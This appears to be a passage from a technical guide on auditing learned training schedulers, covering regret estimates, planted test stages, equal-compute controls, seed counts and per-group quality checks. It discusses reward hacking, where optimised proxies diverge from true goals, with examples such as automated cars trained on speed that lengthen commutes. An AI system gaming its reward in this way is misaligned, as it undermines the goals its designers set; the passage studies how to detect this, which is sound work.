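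Calculating regret requires the best policy for every level, which is rarely available, so schedulers use estimates. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has earned on the level and subtracts the return its value network predicts. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed the network's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. Both estimates depend on the value network being accurate. If an agent reliably earns the maximum possible return of 0.9 on a level but its network predicts 0.5, MaxMC gives 0.4 even though the regret is zero.

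Rutherford's group took one trained agent in a simulated robot-navigation task and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate. For each level, they compared two scores, MaxMC and positive value loss, with the agent's success rate p and with p(1 − p), which they call learnability. On solvable levels, regret should fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. It also did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already solved ranked alongside useful ones. The group claims in the abstract that the estimates correlate with success rate instead of regret, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

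Even so, the schedulers selected levels poorly. The table shows the levels that three of them kept for training, averaged over the run. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) and ACCEL are existing methods. Rutherford and colleagues propose the third, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which measures success rates directly.

| Scheduler | Median success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
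| PLR with MaxMC | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 100% | 0.01 |
| SFL | 61% | 0.22 |

The agent had little left to learn from most of the levels in the first two rows. A scheduler acts mostly on its highest scores, which often have the largest errors, so an auditor should inspect what the scheduler selects as well as the correlation.

Researchers still use these estimates. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, use positive value loss to decide which environments to train on more, and interpret a high value as a sign of learning potential.

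### When a good proxy stops working

A reward can pass the correlation test and still mislead a scheduler that maximises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of this risk. Applied to a scheduler, let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total proxy reward under schedule π, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected final quality of the generator. The proxy is hackable if there are two schedules π and π′ such that

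$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, the proxy and the real goal rank at least one pair of schedules in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

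Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if raising the expected value of one can never lower that of the other. They proved that when policies can choose at random with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if one reward scores every policy equally or both rank all policies in the same order. A scheduler that assigns probabilities to stages has this kind of freedom, so an auditor can't expect to find a convenient proxy that is safe for every possible schedule.

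Comparing two schedules can be enough to show that a proxy is hackable. If one schedule gets a total reward of 300 and an FID of 24, while another gets 240 and an FID of 22, and the difference holds up across repeated runs, the proxy gives the worse generator a higher score. But almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the finding alone is weak evidence about whether the scheduler is useful.

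Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a more practical threshold. They start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

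$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r is the true reward, $\tilde r$ the proxy, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ the policy that maximises the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy.

*Correlated Proxies* includes a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximise average speed, which seems a sensible reward because higher speed goes with shorter commutes under normal driving. After training, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

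For a training scheduler, uniform sampling is the natural base policy. The auditor should measure the correlation between reward and progress in a uniform run, then again at late checkpoints in the scheduler's own run. If the correlation is strong in the uniform run but weak in the scheduler's, that would mean the scheduler has moved into conditions where its reward no longer tracks progress. Whether this matters depends on the final generator, so the audit should also compare that generator with one trained under uniform sampling.

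### Stages with known answers

An auditor can also replace one stage with an artificial one whose right allocation is obvious. Graves and colleagues used the same principle in their tests on generated text. Three artificial stages cover the main ways a reward can go wrong.

| Planted stage | How to make it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Pair each input with the target for an unrelated image | Fall to the exploration minimum once the student has learned the average target |
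| Already mastered | Use jumps of length zero | Fall to the exploration minimum |
| Neglected | Block a normal stage for 2,000 updates, then release it | Return to it if training there now helps most |

A scheduler rewarded for high loss fails the noise test immediately. One whose reward is based on a running baseline should pass in the long run, although lucky batches can make it sample noise more often for a while.

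At the mastered stage, the boundary condition of consistency distillation makes the loss and the gradient exactly zero, so the scheduler receives a reward of zero every time it chooses that stage. If the other stages have out-of-date baselines and produce negative rewards, zero is the highest reward available. The scheduler could then spend much of the run on a stage that never changes the student.

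The auditor doesn't know in advance how the scheduler should respond to the neglected stage. When the block ends, the auditor therefore trains four copies of the generator, each on a different stage, as in the progress test, to find out which stage would benefit most. If the neglected stage clearly benefits most, the auditor counts how many updates the scheduler takes to start choosing it more than a quarter of the time. The auditor also runs uniform sampling from the same checkpoint. If the stage recovers more slowly under the scheduler than under uniform sampling, that counts against the scheduler.

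Testing a scheduler only on solvable levels may not reveal a flaw in its score. *No Regrets* tested a scheduler that scored levels by their failure rate, 1 − p. The scheduler matched SFL on single-agent robot navigation when every level was solvable, but did badly when the pool also included impossible levels, because it kept choosing them.

Replacing a stage is better than adding one, because a fifth stage would enlarge a ranking-based Q-table to 120 rows and slow the scheduler's learning. Each test has to last longer than the main exploration phase, because most choices in that phase are random. Testing three planted stages three times each, at 30,000 updates per test, takes 270,000 updates, or 2.7 full runs. The auditor can reduce this by starting from a checkpoint saved after the scheduler has learned which stages to choose.

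### Controls at equal compute

The central comparison is between generators trained with different schedules but with the same model, losses and total compute. Besides the learned scheduler, the audit needs four controls:

- uniform sampling
- a fixed allocation, which draws each stage at random with the average share it had in the learned run
- a random order, which cuts the learned run's list of choices into blocks of 1,000 updates and shuffles the blocks
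- a replayed schedule, which follows the recorded list in its original order but ignores all feedback.

Each comparison in the table changes one aspect of the schedule.

| Comparison | What a difference measures |
|---|---|
| Uniform and fixed allocation | Effect of the overall shares |
| Fixed allocation and random order | Effect of concentrating on some stages for short periods |
| Random order and replay | Effect of the order over the whole run |
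| Replay and learned scheduler | Effect of responding to the current run |

Suppose the FIDs are 24.0 for uniform sampling, 23.2 for the fixed allocation, 23.1 for the random order, 22.4 for the replay and 22.3 for the learned scheduler. The total improvement is 1.7 points, of which 0.8 comes from the overall shares and 0.7 from the order. Responding to feedback contributes only 0.1. The scheduler found a good schedule in this example, but the designers could reuse that schedule without running the scheduler again.

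The replay needs a new random seed, the number that determines the data order and the noise. With the original seed, a replay would repeat the original run almost exactly, so comparing the two would not reveal any effect of feedback. A same-seed replay is still useful for checking that the log is complete.

#### How many runs

A difference between two runs can easily be chance, so every schedule needs several seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, the number of runs per schedule needed to detect a difference of δ is roughly

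$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If FID has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs of the same schedule, an auditor needs about six runs per schedule for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.2 points, the auditor needs 36 runs per schedule.

Five schedules with six seeds each would take 30 full runs. The auditor can reduce this by running the learned scheduler and uniform sampling first. If the learned scheduler does no better than uniform sampling, the designers' claim has failed and the remaining controls are unnecessary, because there is no advantage to explain.

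A comparison at equal compute has to count everything the scheduler uses, such as extra measurements and tuning runs. In the multi-agent tests in *No Regrets*, every method trained for the same number of updates, but SFL's advantage came with 38% more computing time than ACCEL used (25.2 hours per run compared with 18.3, on one type of graphics card). In most of the other tests, Rutherford's group limited SFL's training so that its total time matched a competing method's. They also tuned SFL with fewer runs (60, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL).

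#### Random order and lucky searches

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?* and showed why these controls matter. They ranked the training images by difficulty and gradually enlarged the training set, adding images from easy to hard, from hard to easy or in random order, with 180 timetables for each order. On the standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets with normal training times, none of the orders was significantly better than ordinary training, and random order did as well as the other two.

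Many of the timetables at first appeared to work because they beat the average of 540 ordinary runs, but with 180 timetables, some would do so by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group average as the baseline. Against this baseline, the apparent advantage disappeared. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 180 timetables with no effect, each averaged over three runs, will beat the overall average by about 0.47 points.

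Easy-to-hard order beat ordinary training when training lasted only 1,760 or 352 updates instead of 17,600. At 352 updates, random order with a growing dataset also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from starting with less data. Easy-to-hard order helped by a large margin when many labels were wrong. The best timetables at 20% and 60% wrong labels effectively left out the mislabelled images for the whole run, so their success could be due entirely to which data they used, not its order.

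All of these curricula were fixed before training and could not adapt to the model, so the results don't rule out a benefit from a learned scheduler. They do show that its designers should compare it with a random order and run an equally large search for the baseline.

#### A text-to-image comparison

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for image generation in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated 10,000 prompts at ten levels of difficulty, based on the number of objects, attributes and relations in the scene. They used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow the prompts, and measured its accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts.

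Accuracy was 42% without the synthetic curriculum, which matches the model's score before any of this training (42.08%). It peaked at 52.1% with the prompts in random order, and at 54.6% with the best order, which moved gradually from easy to hard. Training on these prompts at all therefore accounts for 10.1 of the 12.6 points gained, or about 80%, and their order accounts for at most the remaining 2.5 points.

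Even the 2.5-point difference is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues report only one peak score per schedule. If each GenEval prompt counted as a single pass or fail, a score near 53% would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The comparison also changes how much training each difficulty level gets, as well as the order. With a steady pace and a narrow focus, a gradual schedule gives the easiest and hardest levels only about half as much training as each level in between. A control that matches the gradual schedule's average share of training for each level would show whether this mattered.

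The choice of levels had a much larger effect than their order. The untrained model averaged 54.9% across five benchmarks. Training it on all ten levels raised that average to 66.6%, but training it on only the three easiest lowered it to 40.9%, and training it on only the three hardest lowered it to 42.4%. A scheduler that drops most of the levels could therefore leave a model worse than it was before training.

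#### Short and long runs

The auditor should repeat the main comparison with at least two training lengths. *When Do Curricula Work?* found that, on clean data, curricula helped only in the shorter runs. Similarly, *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) found that in a simplified mathematical model of training, a curriculum speeds up learning but has little effect on final performance. A scheduler with this effect could still save a lot of compute, but its designers should claim faster training, not a better final generator.

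If the learning rate falls towards zero at the end of training, a short run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not a fair substitute. Within a single mathematical model, either easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order can look better depending on the settings, so each control should also be tuned separately, with the same number of trials.

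### Swapping the reward

If the learned scheduler beats the controls, the auditor can test whether its reward is responsible by changing the reward while keeping the scheduler's state, learning rule, exploration and set of stages the same.

| Replacement reward | Result that counts against the original |
|---|---|
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | Generator is just as good |
| Original reward with the sign reversed | Generator is just as good |
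| Measured progress on held-out data | Generator is clearly better |

The random rewards that replace the original ones need the same average and spread, because some schedulers favour the stage with the highest estimated reward more strongly when rewards are larger. A scheduler given random rewards still follows the highest estimate, so it can concentrate on one stage for a while and then move to another rather than sampling uniformly. If it trains a generator as good as the one trained with the original reward, the original reward contributed nothing beyond this random variation.

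If none of the replacements makes a difference, the choice of stage probably matters little for this generator. Held-out progress takes much more compute than the other rewards, so the auditor can leave it until random and reversed rewards have shown that the reward matters. Each replacement needs as many seeds as the main comparison.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the usual regret estimates in PLR and ACCEL with learnability, and replaced learnability in SFL with positive value loss. Learnability outperformed the MaxMC regret estimate in PLR and ACCEL, and SFL with learnability outperformed all the other combinations. This is good evidence that the scores were limiting the older schedulers.

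To test which part of the learnability score, p(1 − p), was useful, Rutherford's group replaced it with a rule that gave the same score to every level the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This rule did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat all the existing methods on robot navigation and on XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks. Much of the score's advantage therefore came from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solved.

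A test meant to change only a scheduler's reward can easily change something else too. Wang and colleagues compared three formulas for prompt difficulty, and their own did best. But they sampled the training prompts evenly across difficulty levels, so changing the formula probably also changed which prompts the model trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether their formula ordered the prompts better or selected better ones.

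### Quality by stage and by content

A schedule can raise a generator's average score while making part of its output worse. If it improves accuracy by two points on 90% of prompts and lowers it by ten points on the rest, the average still rises by 0.8 points. The final test therefore compares the generators from the control runs in more detail, which needs no further training.

The auditor can test each stage by replacing the student with the teacher at that stage alone. The teacher covers the stage in 25 small steps, and the student makes the other three jumps. If this lowers FID by three points at stage 3 for the generator trained with the learned scheduler, but by only one point for the generator trained with uniform sampling, the learned schedule has left more harmful errors at that stage. Testing all four stages with 10,000 images each takes 1.12 million network passes per generator.

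This is more informative than the held-out error at each stage because it measures the effect on finished images, but it can miss errors that several stages cause together.

To check content, the auditor divides prompts into groups such as people, written text, counting, spatial relations and rare objects. For a language model, the groups could be subjects, languages or types of problem. The goal written before the run sets the acceptable decline for each group. If nothing has changed and the groups are independent, testing 20 groups at a 5% significance level gives a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse. Any apparent decline therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

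Groups chosen by hand can miss the cases that matter. Rutherford and colleagues instead looked for each agent's worst levels:

1. They sampled 10,000 random levels that were solvable, and ran the agent ten times on each.
2. They picked the levels with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1%.
3. They ran the agent again on those levels and reported the new average.

The repetition in the last step is essential. If an agent had a true success rate of 90% on every level, the 1% of levels with the worst results over ten attempts each would average only about 58%, through bad luck alone. When the agent was retested on those levels, the average would return to 90%.

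On single-agent robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success over the full set of levels, but SFL was clearly better on the worst ones. Someone auditing a scheduler for an image model could make the same comparison using thousands of prompts and an automatic check of whether each image matches its prompt. The result would depend on the check's accuracy, which may be lower for unusual images.

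### What a small audit can miss

Even a scheduler that passes every test could fail under different conditions. An audit compares only a few schedules, and Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies has a non-trivial pair of rewards that is unhackable, meaning that a policy change that raises one never lowers the other. Agreement between reward and quality on five schedules therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on a sixth, which the scheduler might find on new data or in a longer run. The measurements are also proxies. A schedule could improve held-out error, FID and prompt accuracy while making images less varied in a way none of them detects.

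Most designers can't afford 30 runs of a large model, so they will audit a small one. This can make a scheduler look worse than it is, because a skewed schedule may harm a small student more than a large one. Short runs can also make a curriculum look better than it would in a long run. And if the first 20,000 updates are mostly exploration, a 30,000-update audit will show little of the scheduler's learned behaviour.

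A short audit may end before some failures appear. Skalse and colleagues describe published cases in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Results may not transfer between tasks either. In *No Regrets*, a score that favoured levels with low but non-zero success rates did about as well as p(1 − p) on robot navigation but did poorly on XLand-Minigrid. A score that favoured high success rates did much worse on robot navigation but came closest to p(1 − p) on XLand-Minigrid. Wu and colleagues replicated their main findings on a larger set of food photographs, but they warn against applying them to very different tasks and training regimes, because they tested many curricula on few kinds of task and model.

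A designer can repeat the main comparison at several model sizes to get some idea of whether the result will hold at full size. If the scheduler's FID advantage is 1.6 points for the smallest student, 0.9 for one twice as large and 0.4 for one four times as large, it may well disappear at full size. The log and the progress test take little enough compute to repeat on the full-size run, where the designer can use them to check whether the reward still tracks progress. Showing that the final generator is better than one trained with uniform sampling requires at least one full-size uniform run.
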